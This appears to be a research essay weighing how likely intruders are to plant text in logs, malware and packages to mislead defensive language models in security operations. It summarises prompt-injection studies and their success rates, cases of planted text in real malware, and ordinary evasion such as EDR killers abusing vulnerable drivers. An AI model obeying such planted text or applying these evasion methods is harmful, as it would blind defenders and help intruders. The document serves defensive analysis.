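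They also assumed a defender who had not prepared for the attack. Their own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces whatever a visitor wrote with a neutral placeholder before the agent reads the log. None of the attacks succeeded against it, and the agent solved 17 of 36 ordinary repair tasks, compared with 18 without the defence. A SOC that replaced all such text would lose much more, because the text an intruder sends is often the evidence an analyst needs.

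Two other studies give less reason to think extra copies help. Emerging Evaluations Project planted text in the browser identifier of web requests to try to make a model tell analysts to report the incident to the attacker's email address. In a batch of ten records, the attack succeeded in 60.4 per cent of runs with one planted record. With several, it succeeded in only 13.6 per cent, although the planted records reached the model every time. The repeated text may have looked like noise instead of an instruction.

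*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested planted text in command lines, written justifications for access and other fields that an attacker could write. When every such field in an attack's own events contained planted text, a small Google model, Flash-Lite, closed one case because of the text and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. The larger Gemini 4 closed none. In this test, filling every field seems to have left the intruder slightly worse off, but verdicts also changed for other reasons in about 10 per cent of cases, so differences this small are unreliable.

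Extra copies mainly solve the problem of reaching the model. They don't change the analyst's request or the form of the answer, which affect every copy in the same way. Suppose that half of all SOCs demand an exact form, and that text works 3 per cent of the time in those SOCs and 62.5 per cent in the others, the averages from Nakajima's table. One attempt at a random SOC works about 33 per cent of the time. If five attempts on the same SOC were fully independent, at least one would work about 86 per cent of the time. But a SOC that demands the form does so at every attempt, so the real chance is lower:

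0.5 × (1 − 0.97⁵) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.375⁵) ≈ 0.57

An intruder could vary the wording to suit several possible setups, which might recover part of the difference. But each extra copy or version gives someone another chance to notice the text, which raises d in the earlier inequality.

### What newer models change

Better models generally seem harder to steer. In the AIOpsDoom tests, the success rate was 96 per cent on GPT-4o and 84 per cent on the newer GPT-4.1. Both Claude models did well in Shah's April 2026 tests. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, planted text never caused Gemini 4, the newest model in any of these studies, to close a case. Most of the high success rates come from models now well behind the best available.

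The Gemini 4 result is encouraging for defenders but rests on few cases. When text was planted in half of the writable fields, the model saw it in only seven cases. The text failed in all seven, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35 per cent. The strings were also fixed and mostly direct, and strings of this kind failed in the AIOpsDoom tests and the Pandey and Bhujang tests as well. The study calls them a weak test, and the result provides little evidence about text that an attacker has tuned to the model.

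With a better model, planted text can also expose the intruder. Gemini 4 escalated cases to malicious when the planted text was in an attack's own events. This is worse for the intruder than having the text ignored, because the text gave the SOC the evidence it needed.

Defenders do not always use the newest models. Nakajima favoured open-weight models for forensic work because they keep sensitive data away from outside services, and Emerging Evaluations Project tested five small models partly because they are cheap enough to run on large volumes of logs. In batches of ten records, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the planted instruction every time, whether or not the intruder had disguised it. Phi-3 Mini followed it in only 2.4 per cent of runs across all conditions, but a model may score well because it is bad at following any instructions, including the analyst's.

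### Why laboratory rates are not field rates

The studies also measured different things, so averaging their percentages would be misleading.

| Study | Models | What counted as success | How the text reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima | gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | The agent hides a malicious task | The agent requests a list that contains it |
| Pandey and Bhujang | gpt-4o-mini | A wrong label, a misleading summary or advice to do nothing | The researchers supply the record |
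| Shah | Eight, from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent tries to run the planted command | The agent reads a prepared log |
| Pasquini and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | The agent chooses the harmful repair | The website has to log it and the agent has to find it |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3 Mini | The summary follows the planted instruction | Search software has to select the record |
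| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | Gemini 4 and Flash-Lite | The model closes a case because of the text | The text has to be in the evidence the model sees |

An overall rate also depends on how often the researchers ran each condition. Emerging Evaluations Project's figure of 16.1 per cent is an average over nine conditions, each with the same number of runs. Most of the successes came from the three conditions with batches of ten records. A SOC that usually summarises ten records at a time would face a much higher risk than the average suggests, and one that summarises a hundred would face almost none, at least from this text on these models. Estimating a rate in the field would require knowing how often real SOCs use each setup and how often real intruders write each kind of text.

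Talos's figure of 35 per cent, used earlier as an estimate of s, has the same problem. It is the rate for the best techniques, so an intruder who can't tell which techniques are best should expect a lower one. Fetterman's summary also leaves out the models, the prompts and the number of runs. The figure could describe a technique that works about a third of the time in every setup, or one that nearly always works in a third of setups and fails in the rest. The difference matters to an intruder with a single target. In Nakajima's tests, many of the results for a given model and request were close to 0 or 100 per cent, which makes the second pattern plausible.

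Two posters at DEF CON 34 address parts of this gap. Seymour followed text through a real company's pipeline and catalogued which attacker-controlled fields survive on their way into its SIEM. Wilson, in *The Weight of Evidence*, built a representative triage agent and sorted ways to tamper with its evidence into four types. Seymour's design is closer to what an intruder would face, but his abstract gives no success rates. Even a precise rate from that company might be wrong for another whose analysts ask their models different questions.

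## Why not evade detection in the usual ways?

Intruders can keep a defensive model from analyzing an attack at all by using a stolen password, a device that nobody monitors or a tool that switches off security software. They use all three routinely, which is the best reason to expect that planting text to mislead the model will stay rare.

### Getting in with a password instead of a file

In its annual threat report, CrowdStrike (2026) found that 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. The intruders used valid accounts, normal login procedures and cloud services the victim had already approved. These attacks have no malicious file in which to put a comment like GuardBreaker's. But because the figure is a share of detections, CrowdStrike noticed something in each of these attacks, and a defensive model could have read the resulting alert.

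Estimates of how often intruders depend on stolen or misused accounts run from 9 to almost 90 per cent, mainly because investigators count different things. Sophos (2026) traced 67 per cent of 661 cases to identity-related causes, which include stolen passwords, password guessing and phishing. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives nearly 90 per cent of more than 750 incidents, but it counts every case in which a weakness in accounts or permissions played a material part. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found 9 per cent, but counted only intruders who first got in with stolen credentials. SecurityWeek reports that 32 per cent of Mandiant's cases began with an exploited software flaw. Most intruders probably use somebody's account at some stage, even if many first get in another way.

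A valid account also helps an intruder evade a model. The login has a correct password and perhaps an unfamiliar location, which could be explained by an employee's business trip. Adding a sentence addressed to the model in the browser identifier makes the login look strange.

Once inside a network, many intruders use programs that the victim's own administrators might use. Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) describes ransomware groups that control machines with commercial remote-management software and send stolen data out with well-known tunnelling and file-copying tools. The most widely abused program in Halcyon's *ROC STAR REPORT February 2026* (2026) was ScreenConnect, a remote-support product that attackers used at 205 organisations that month. Blocking ScreenConnect would also lock out legitimate support staff.

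Criminals exploit trusted services in the same way. Brown (2026), in *Parasitizing trust*, reports that Talos saw attackers abuse more than 25 legitimate platforms in a year. In two campaigns totalling about 1,400 messages, fraudsters got the retailers Staples and Dell to send genuine order notices with a false helpline number in the shipping or billing details. The emails passed the usual sender checks because the retailers' own systems had sent them. These fraudsters already know how to plant text in a field they control, but they wrote it for people, who can be talked into handing over money on the phone.

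### When the model has nothing to judge

A triage model starts work when an alert arrives, so an intruder who triggers no alerts gains nothing from being able to change the model's verdicts. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, describes an attacker who took full control of a Windows machine, changed its firewall rules and tampered with its EDR software within about seven minutes. The customer's EDR product raised no alerts, so a model triaging its alerts would have had nothing to review. Halcyon benefits from showing that such products need help, and one case can't establish how often this happens.

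Espionage groups go further and hide in equipment that can't run EDR software, such as routers and the devices that handle employees' remote connections (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that runs on such equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. The median espionage case in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for 122 days, compared with 14 days for all cases. An intruder who can stay hidden that long without planted text has little reason to plant any.

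Some criminals finish before defenders can respond. A later CrowdStrike report (2026), covering the first half of 2026, describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Google's triage agent waits five minutes by default before it starts, so even if the takeover had triggered an alert immediately, the agent's verdict would have come too late. *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two ransomware groups have sometimes gone from entry to encryption in less than an hour.

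But these are the fastest cases. Huntress found that ransomware groups took an average of 20 hours in 2025, up from 17 the year before, because they spent longer looking for data to steal. Sophos reports a median of 3.4 hours before an intruder reaches Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on most company networks, and a median of three days before detection. Over 20 hours, a SOC's model could read many alerts about the same intruder, and any of them could lead to the intruder being caught.

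It is also unclear how many undetected intrusions leave no evidence. In 48 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, the victim first learned of the attack from an outsider, such as the police, or from the intruder, for instance through a ransom demand. Some of these victims had no alert, and others had one that nobody pursued. Palo Alto Networks often found afterwards that the evidence had been in the logs all along, but spread over several systems, so the security team had to piece it together by hand. An agent that can search all of those systems may reach a verdict on some intrusions that now go unnoticed, which would give intruders more reason to care what the verdict is.

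### Switching the security software off

A stolen password doesn't help a ransomware group hide the encryption of a company's files, because its program has to change a great many files in a short time, and EDR software is good at spotting that. Many groups now run an EDR killer, a tool that stops or blinds the security software, just before they start encrypting.

ESET's *EDR killers explained beyond the drivers* is based on almost 90 such tools in active use. Of these, 54 exploit vulnerable drivers, the pieces of software through which Windows controls hardware and other low-level functions. The attack works as follows:

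1. The intruder gains administrator rights on the machine.
2. The intruder installs a genuine driver from a legitimate company that has a known flaw. Windows accepts it because the company signed it.
3. The EDR killer uses the flaw to act with the driver's privileges, which are high enough to shut down protected security programs.
4. The intruder starts the encryption program while nothing is watching.

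Other EDR killers are short scripts, or legitimate malware-removal tools that can also remove security products. A smaller group freezes the EDR software or blocks its connection to the SOC instead of shutting it down.

Intruders buy these tools or adapt free code. Sellers who disclose a price ask between hundreds and thousands of dollars. For 24 of the 54 driver-based tools, ESET knows of no public code that the developers could have started from, so they probably did most of the work themselves. According to ESET (2026), a gang called Gentlemen supplies its partners with an EDR killer that has at least eight variants, and the gang often uses newly published driver flaws within days. By Poireault's figures, Gentlemen claimed 214 of the 1,988 ransomware attacks that groups announced in the second quarter of 2026, or about 11 per cent. Halcyon, whose data Poireault reports, now considers disabling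 EDR standard practice among leading groups. Hinton (2026) notes in *Ransomware Crews Switch Off Security Tools Before They Encrypt, Acronis Finds* that MITRE gave such interference its own category in the ATT&CK catalogue in April.

This market shows that criminals will invest in defeating a particular defence once it costs them money. If defensive models began to stop many ransomware attacks, the same developers would have customers for a way around them. But the market also gives criminals tools that disable EDR software, and these have a large practical advantage over planted text. An intruder can see at once whether the software has stopped and try another tool if it hasn't, whereas someone who plants text for a model usually never learns whether it had any effect. ESET has seen a group called Warlock deploy dozens of these EDR killers in a single intrusion until one worked.

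AI is also making the blunter methods easier. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a criminal lab in which AI agents helped develop malware and test it against security products. The lab's tool had nearly 80 modules for trying more than 70 evasion techniques. An intruder with such a lab gets a clear result from every test, because the product either blocks the malware or doesn't.

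Still, an EDR killer can replace planted text only in some cases. It needs administrator rights, whereas anyone can send a web request or publish a package. It works on one machine at a time and only from the moment it runs. By then the SOC already has the machine's earlier records, and a model there may be reading about the suspicious login that came first. ESET points out that encryption may be seconds away by the time an intruder installs the driver, so the alerts that could still save the victim are mostly the earlier ones. Someone who publishes a malicious package can disguise the code or mislead the scanner's model, but can't switch the scanner off without access to the security company's computers.

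### Can the defender always find planted text?

Intruders who evade detection in the usual ways try to leave as little evidence as possible, but planting text adds some. Fetterman argues that the text "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable". This is partly right, because an intruder can hide text from a search of the file, but most ways of doing so also hide it from the model. If the text were always detectable in practice, the chance of exposure (d in the earlier inequality) would be high and few careful intruders would take the risk.

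| How the intruder places the text | Would a search for known phrases find it? | Would the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comment in a script | Yes, if the search includes the phrase | Yes, if the harness passes on comments |
| Encrypted until the program runs | Not in the file | Only if someone runs the program and the harness passes on what it produces |
| Assembled from pieces at run time | Usually not in the file | As above, unless the model works out the sentence from the code |
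| New wording or another language | Often not | Yes |
| A field in a log | Only if somebody also searches the logs | Yes, if the harness includes the field |

Encryption and run-time assembly mostly help an intruder when defenders search the files but give the model something else to read, such as a record of what the program did in a test environment. A simple encoding has a similar drawback, and the encoded orders that Pandey and Bhujang tried never worked in the sorting and summary tests. Rewording the orders is more useful, because the model understands a sentence it has never seen, while a search for fixed phrases would miss it.

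The defender does have one firm advantage because it runs the harness. Whatever form the text takes on the way, it has to reach the model as something the model can interpret, and a SOC can save exactly what the model received and examine it later.

Planted text is "always detectable" in the sense that a defender can keep and inspect it, but that doesn't mean a filter will catch it before the model reads it. The two commercial filters in Shah's tests missed nearly every planted text. A stricter filter would raise false alarms, since programmers now write notes for coding assistants in many harmless projects, and security researchers store examples of planted text in theirs.

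Late discovery does little harm to a ransomware group, but an espionage group could lose access to several victims at once. Anyone who finds a reused sentence in one place can search for it elsewhere, as Talos did with FRUITSHELL's comment. Such searches can also draw attention to a file that might otherwise go unnoticed.

### When the model reports the text

The model may notice the planted text without help from a filter and treat it as a sign of an attack, as Gemini 4 and the AIOpsDoom agent sometimes did. This matters most in attacks that the model would otherwise have missed. Suppose that a model catches 60 attacks out of 100, which matches the best of the five ordinary triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested, and that every attack carries planted text. If the text misleads the model in 35 per cent of the attacks it would have caught, 21 more attacks go undetected. If the model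 notices the text in half of the 40 attacks it would have missed, and the SOC treats that as an alarm, 20 more are detected, so the intruder gets only one extra attack through in 100.

Better wording would improve that balance for the intruder, because disguised text works more often and attracts less notice, while a better model would worsen it. The result also depends on what the SOC does when a model mentions an injection attempt. Some harnesses have a field for reporting one, which can trigger an alert, but in others the remark may only appear in the middle of a summary that nobody reads.

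### A replacement for ordinary evasion, or an addition?

In the known cases, intruders didn't have to choose between ordinary evasion and targeting the model, so the argument that ordinary evasion is easier isn't decisive. FRUITSHELL, Skynet and the Hades packages all combined planted text with disguised or encrypted code, and ESET found the group behind GuardBreaker using conventional checks for analysis tools in other attacks.

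Fetterman explains that encryption and similar tricks obstruct the tools that take a program apart, while planted text targets the next step, when software passes the extracted text to a language model. A malware author who has dealt with the first step may still want protection at the second. The two methods conflict somewhat, because encrypting a whole program also encrypts any message inside it. The author has to leave the message readable, and a clear English sentence stands out in a file where everything else is scrambled.

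So for malware, the choice is usually between ordinary evasion alone and ordinary evasion with a comment added. The better ordinary evasion works, the fewer attacks the comment can save and the more it can expose. The table applies the earlier illustrative values (a 30 per cent chance that a model's verdict decides the case and a 35 per cent chance that the comment steers it) to 100 intrusions. It assumes that exposure harms the intruder as much as escape benefits them, and that adding the comment takes no effort or money.

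| Intrusions that ordinary evasion hides | Others that planted text would rescue | Highest acceptable chance of exposing a hidden one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 8.4 | 42% |
| 50 of 100 | 5.3 | 10.5% |
| 80 of 100 | 2.1 | 2.6% |
| 95 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

In the first row, 80 intrusions would fail without the text, which saves 8.4 of them (80 × 0.3 × 0.35). The text could expose up to 42 per cent of the 20 that would otherwise stay hidden before the intruder was worse off. Someone who sends out mass-produced malware and expects defenders to catch most of it is in roughly this position, as is someone who publishes malicious packages and knows that scanners will read them within hours. Even if ordinary evasion is easier, that gives neither of them a reason to leave out the text.

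The last row is closer to the situation of an espionage group on an unmonitored router, or of someone who logs in with a stolen password during working hours. The argument applies fully to these intruders. Planted text could rescue one intrusion in 200 and might draw attention to 190 others. The intruder may also have no file to add the text to, and would then have to put a sentence into a log that otherwise looks normal.

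Effective text also takes more work than the comment in FRUITSHELL. Reaching the 35 per cent rate of Talos's best techniques may take hours of testing. A criminal could spend those hours adapting an EDR killer and see immediately whether it works. The ease of adding a comment therefore helps explain why some intruders include a crude one, but it is weaker evidence that many will develop an effective one.

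Intruders do put effort into prompts when the benefit is more direct. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 intruders injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands that stole credentials and cryptocurrency. The victims used these tools for ordinary work rather than defence, so the cases do not count as attempts to mislead a defensive model. They do show that many intruders will use prompt injection when it gets them something that a stolen password or an EDR killer would not.

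## What did intruders do about earlier automated defences?

Intruders have faced automated defences for decades. They developed many tricks against some of them but rarely exploited well-publicised weaknesses in others. A language model that reads files or alerts is the latest of these defences, so this record gives a rough base rate for how often intruders will plant text to manipulate one.

### Sandboxes

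A sandbox runs a suspicious file on an isolated machine and records what the file does. Security companies came to rely on sandboxes after malware writers began compressing and encrypting their code, which made files hard to judge without running them. Malware writers responded with programs that check for signs of a sandbox and do nothing harmful if they find one. These signs can include a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), unusually little memory, or a sped-up clock.

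In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs through a tool that recognises 53 techniques for evading analysis. When a program checks whether it is being analysed, the tool gives false answers where necessary so that the program keeps running and reveals its other checks. The tool found at least one technique in 32 per cent of malware from 2016 and 40.4 per cent of malware from 2020, compared with 8.4 per cent of harmless programs.

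Many of these techniques hinder human analysts more than sandboxes. Maffia and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of recent samples checked for a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program, and about 20 per cent checked for a virtual machine. These must be percentages of the evasive samples, since only 40 per cent of all samples used any evasion technique. If so, about 8 per cent of malware in 2020 checked for a virtual machine, and some of the rest used timing or memory checks that can also reveal a sandbox.

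The security company Picus reports a higher figure for 2025, based on more than 1.1 million malicious files. According to Fixed Intel, a website that covers the study, 20 per cent of the files tried to evade sandboxes or virtual machines. (The site gives the number of files as 221,054, but that is about 20 per cent of 1.1 million, so it is probably the number that used the technique.) eSecurity Planet's *Picus Red Report 2026 Shows Attackers Favor Stealth Over Disruption* ranks this as the year's fourth most common technique. It had been missing from the top of Picus's list for the previous two years.

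It is harder to say how quickly sandbox evasion spread, because the earlier estimates that Maffia and colleagues collected contradict one another. In 2009, Bayer and colleagues found techniques tailored to a sandbox called Anubis in only 0.03 per cent of the 901,294 files submitted to it. Lindorfer and colleagues later found attempts to evade Anubis in 25.56 per cent of their samples. In 2012, Branco and colleagues reported checks for virtual machines in 81.4 per cent of 883 samples. Differences in method probably explain much of the variation. Sandbox evasion may have become common within a few years, but the only consistent series starts in 2016, when about a third of malware already used some form of evasion.

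The 2009 figure works out at one file in about 3,300, and the estimate given earlier for planted text was one in 580,000. If both are roughly right, planted text is now about 170 times rarer than tricks against one particular sandbox were in 2009.

Sandbox evasion spread partly through copying. Researchers documented each trick, and a public project, Al-Khaser, collected working examples, so people with little expertise could add them to their malware. Malware authors could also buy commercial protection software, made for purposes such as preventing piracy, that includes checks for sandboxes. Most made only a limited effort, and the typical evasive sample used one technique.

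Intruders also dropped tricks that stopped being useful. In 2016 and 2017, the most common technique was to look for a network address belonging to VirtualBox, a popular program for running virtual machines. By 2020 it had fallen out of the top 20. Maffia and colleagues suggest this was because companies had moved so many of their servers onto virtual machines that malware avoiding such machines missed its intended targets.

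### Innocent words in spam and malware

A spam filter that learns from text scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores. In the early 2000s, spammers responded by padding their messages with words common in legitimate mail to outweigh the suspicious ones. They didn't need to see the filter's scores, because most filters treat those words as signs of legitimate mail.

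In 2019, researchers demonstrated a more precise version against the security company Proofpoint. They built a copy of its email filter, learned from the copy which words got good scores, and used those words to get malicious emails past the real filter. PromptRiskDB's *Evade AI Model*, which reproduces entries from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this as an exercise, not a criminal incident.

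The same year, the Australian company Skylight Cyber found a similar weakness in an antivirus product from Cylance, which used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. The network gave too much weight to strings of text found in some legitimate software. Skylight Cyber took strings like these from the video game Rocket League and appended them to malware, which still ran. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reports that Cylance then missed almost 90 per cent of 384 malicious programs. Cylance's own tests found that the trick worked 50 per cent of the time, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Even the lower rate could have helped an unskilled attacker, who could use the trick on any program without rewriting it.

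But none of these accounts reports that a criminal did so, and PromptRiskDB lists this case as an exercise too. The timing may explain why. Skylight Cyber announced the bypass on 18 July 2019 without publishing the strings, and Cylance began sending customers an automatic fix three days later. Skylight Cyber added the strings to *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) on 7 September. They still worked on the home edition then, but a criminal interested in business networks had little reason to copy them.

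Criminals did use a cruder form of the same idea. In January 2020, researchers found text from news stories about Donald Trump's impeachment in samples of TrickBot, a widespread family of malware. Trend Micro reports that one sample had passages from The Independent in the fields for the file's description and original name. Attackers control these fields and could now use them to address a language model. Vitali Kremez, one of the researchers, said the text was meant to get the file past machine-learning engines by making it resemble harmless software. A crypter, a program that disguises malware before it is distributed, added the text. According to TechRadar's *Malware strains using coronavirus to avoid detection*, the crypters for TrickBot and another family, Emotet, later switched to stories about the coronavirus.

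These samples appeared six months after the Cylance bypass, but the bypass may not have inspired them, since spammers had been adding innocent words to their messages for years. The criminals used the general idea of adding innocent content, which might help against many products, but apparently not the exact Cylance bypass, which worked on only one.

### Cheap tricks instead of gradients

An attacker who has a model's parameters can in principle calculate how to change a file or picture so that the model misjudges it, which works much better than guessing. The calculation uses the gradient, which measures how small changes to an input would change the model's output. Academic researchers have studied such attacks extensively, but *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals prefer simpler methods.

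Researchers searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also cite a 2020 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30 per cent of cyberattacks by 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs crafted to fool a model. Nothing in their evidence suggests that attacks on AI came close to that share.

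Their best evidence comes from a commercial system that looks for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers examined 4,600 of these before they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the system. The phishers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped an image on 20. Others had left out the name or the logo. None of these methods requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used some of them for decades.

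If the unexamined pages were similar, the month's total would be about 200 deliberate attempts, or at most about one page in a thousand. But Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages that left the system uncertain. A very good attack would have made the system confident that the page was harmless, so it wouldn't have been among the 9,174. They also admit that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, even for the pages they examined. In the slides for a 2023 talk, they write "We cannot prove it (yet)".

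It is also unclear how well the simple tricks worked. Apruzzese and colleagues credit the phishers with some success, whereas PromptRiskDB reports that the altered logos fooled one part of the system but other parts caught the pages. An intruder who misleads a SOC's language model may likewise be caught by a detection rule that doesn't process the text.

Intruders prefer simple methods because they save people's time as well as computing. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winning pair needed only 320 queries to the detectors but took 42 days. One person used 608 queries and finished in 12 days, which a criminal would probably consider the better result. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, is quoted as saying the expensive part is building a tool that produces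 varied attacks with "no obvious watermarks". An intruder who pastes the same sentence into every file leaves such a watermark.

Later research has qualified the argument but not overturned it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best instead of calculating a gradient. A weakness may therefore be exploited even if criminals have no interest in gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that look for intrusions in network traffic, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no case has been confirmed. It considers the most practical attack to be changes that require no knowledge of the model.

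In another follow-up, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 participants to tell phishing pages from real ones. Some of the pages came from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had found, and participants spotted these more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The phishers' changes had made the pages harder for the detector to recognise but also less convincing to their victims.

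The argument about gradients is a reason to think intruders are less likely to use elaborate attacks on language models, such as the near-gibberish strings that Zou and colleagues calculated on open-weight models. It doesn't apply to FRUITSHELL's comment, which is closer to a blurred logo because it takes almost no effort to write and its author needed no access to a model. If criminals choose the easiest method that might work, they could well choose to plant text in plain English.

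### When malware authors respond to a defence

Check Point Research observes that malware authors are conservative. They often rely on leaked code that is ten years old, and many features that would frustrate analysts have never been built or appeared once and vanished. But it also notes that sandboxes led to hundreds of evasion techniques, and it expects hundreds against AI analysis as well.

Skynet is an example of this conservatism. Besides its planted text, it checks for VirtualBox's network address, a trick that had dropped out of the top 20 five years earlier. The prediction of hundreds of techniques dates from June 2025, and by late summer 2026 only about ten cases of planted text in malware had been publicly described. That is too short a period to prove the prediction wrong, but intruders don't seem to be adopting the method quickly.

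Both observations can be true if malware authors leave their code alone until a defence starts to reduce their number of victims.

| Defence | What criminals did | How easily others could copy it | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Added checks that became common in malware | Very easily, from public code or commercial tools | Avoiding virtual machines began to cost victims |
| Spam filters that learn from text | Added innocent words | Very easily | Filters can learn from the new messages |
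| Cylance's antivirus | No reported use of the published strings | Easily, but only after 7 September 2019 | A fix for most customers came before the strings did |
| Detectors of phishing pages | Blurred, cropped or removed logos | Very easily | People noticed the altered pages more often |

Criminals responded most where many potential victims used the defence, where it blocked attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and where criminals could copy a trick that kept working and left the attack intact. These conditions come from only four cases, all well known. There is little record of defences that nobody bothered to evade, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how often criminals respond.

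### How far defensive language models meet these conditions

Defensive language models are common enough to matter, since perhaps a third to two-fifths of SOCs regularly use AI to help sort alerts. It is less clear that they block attacks that would otherwise succeed. In many SOCs a person still reviews the model's verdict, and intruders who use stolen passwords or EDR killers may never need to mislead a model. Package scanners come closer to doing so, because a malicious package stops benefiting its author once a scanner catches it.

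Planted text is easy to copy, as the reuse of FRUITSHELL's comment shows, but text that works once won't reliably work again. The author of a sandbox check can test it on a virtual machine at home, and if it works there, it will usually work on any similar machine. Planted text offers no such assurance because its effect depends on the model and the analyst's request, so other criminals have little reason to put effort into it.

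Unlike a check that avoids virtual machines, planted text doesn't make malware less effective on a victim's computer, but it is more incriminating. Some harmless programs use the techniques that Maffia and colleagues studied, so a defender who blocked every program that used one would also block legitimate software. Harmless software has much less reason to contain a message telling an AI system that the software is harmless.

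The comparison with earlier defences is weakest on the skill an attack requires. Skylight Cyber had to work out which strings Cylance's network favoured, and even the fastest team in the phishing contest needed 12 days, whereas anyone who can write a sentence can attempt to mislead a language model. Crude attempts can therefore appear long before defensive models hinder criminals much, and they are weaker evidence of how seriously criminals take those models than the same number of new sandbox checks would be.

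Plain language also makes the defence harder to complete. Maffia and colleagues could list the 53 publicly documented techniques and write code to recognise each one. Cylance could remove the features that Skylight Cyber had exploited, although CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining ones. Nobody can list every sentence that might mislead a language model, so if planted text becomes worthwhile, intruders will probably keep finding new wording.

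One likely way for planted text to spread is through people who sell tools to other criminals. TrickBot and Emotet carried news stories because their crypters, the tools that disguise malware, added them. So far, the known cases of planted text look more like the work of individual authors and groups. If a crypter added a new message to every file, planted text could quickly become common, even in malware from people who had never thought about language models.

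## Is the danger overhyped or underestimated?

Most people who publicly call AI threats overhyped or underestimated are talking about AI and cyberattacks in general, so only part of what they say applies to text that intruders plant for a defensive language model to read. Nearly all of them work for companies that sell security products or services. That is a reason to check their evidence but not to dismiss it, because these companies employ many of the people who see real attacks.

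### Why some practitioners call it hype

Several AI threats have turned out to be much smaller than advertised. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, describes how vendors and news sites spent weeks on PromptLock, supposedly the first AI-powered ransomware. It was a university research project that no criminal had used. The threat intelligence company Intel 471 describes a paper from MIT's Sloan business school that claimed 80 per cent of ransomware attacks used AI. Several security chiefs sent it to the researcher Kevin Beaumont as proof that he had underrated AI, and he found numerous errors in it. Expel's *AI malware* seems to describe the same paper, and reports that executives had used it to justify spending before its publisher withdrew it.

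Many demonstrations also come from companies that sell protection. For *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (2026), Darktrace hid instructions in an email to a business's AI agent, and its own email product identified the attack. Tenet, which demonstrated GhostJacking, also sells a product. Such tests can show that an attack is possible, but the seller chooses the setup and has little reason to publish setups in which the attack fails.

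Hutchins also argues that most criminals take the easiest route that works. They buy malware, phishing and access to company networks as services, which he considers cheaper and better than building their own with AI. They already succeed often enough to have little reason to invest in anything new. He is writing about attackers who use AI, but the same reasoning applies to attackers who try to mislead it. A ransomware group that can buy an EDR killer has less need to write messages to a model.

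Writing for Splunk, which sells software to SOCs, Davis argues in *Separating AI Hype from Reality for Defenders and Adversaries* that attackers want tools that behave the same way every time, and that language models don't. Davis is discussing models that attackers run themselves. The problem is worse for an attacker who plants text for a defender's model to read, because the attacker doesn't control that model and usually can't see its answer.

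The known attempts are crude, which gives sceptics another argument, but crude text doesn't show that only amateurs are interested. Hendrik de Bruin, who heads a security consulting unit at Check Point, told The Stack that Skynet was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication". About a year later, ESET found the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 using an equally simple comment. Vendors have exaggerated other threats, but UAC-0099 planted its comment in a real attack.

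### Why others think it is underestimated

Bruce Schneier and his co-authors call current discussion of attacks on language models "dangerously myopic" in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), published on his own site, Schneier on Security, and not a vendor's. They object to treating prompt injection as a single flaw, and use the term promptware for attacks that can go through the same stages as other malware, including getting in, gaining privileges, spreading to other systems and achieving the attacker's objective. In a SOC, text that only distorts a summary would not get far through these stages, but text that takes over an agent with tools might, and counting only wrong verdicts would miss that danger.

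David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who also has no product to sell, fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection. SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of breaches. Prompt injection breaches could be harder to end because there is no reliable fix like the one for SQL injection.

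Security vendors apply the warning more directly to defensive models. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the prompt injection in the Skynet malware failed, and that the model identified it as an attempted injection, but predicts that such attacks are "only going to get better and more polished". Check Point sells protection against malware, so it benefits from this prediction, but the prediction also follows from how malware authors responded to sandboxes.

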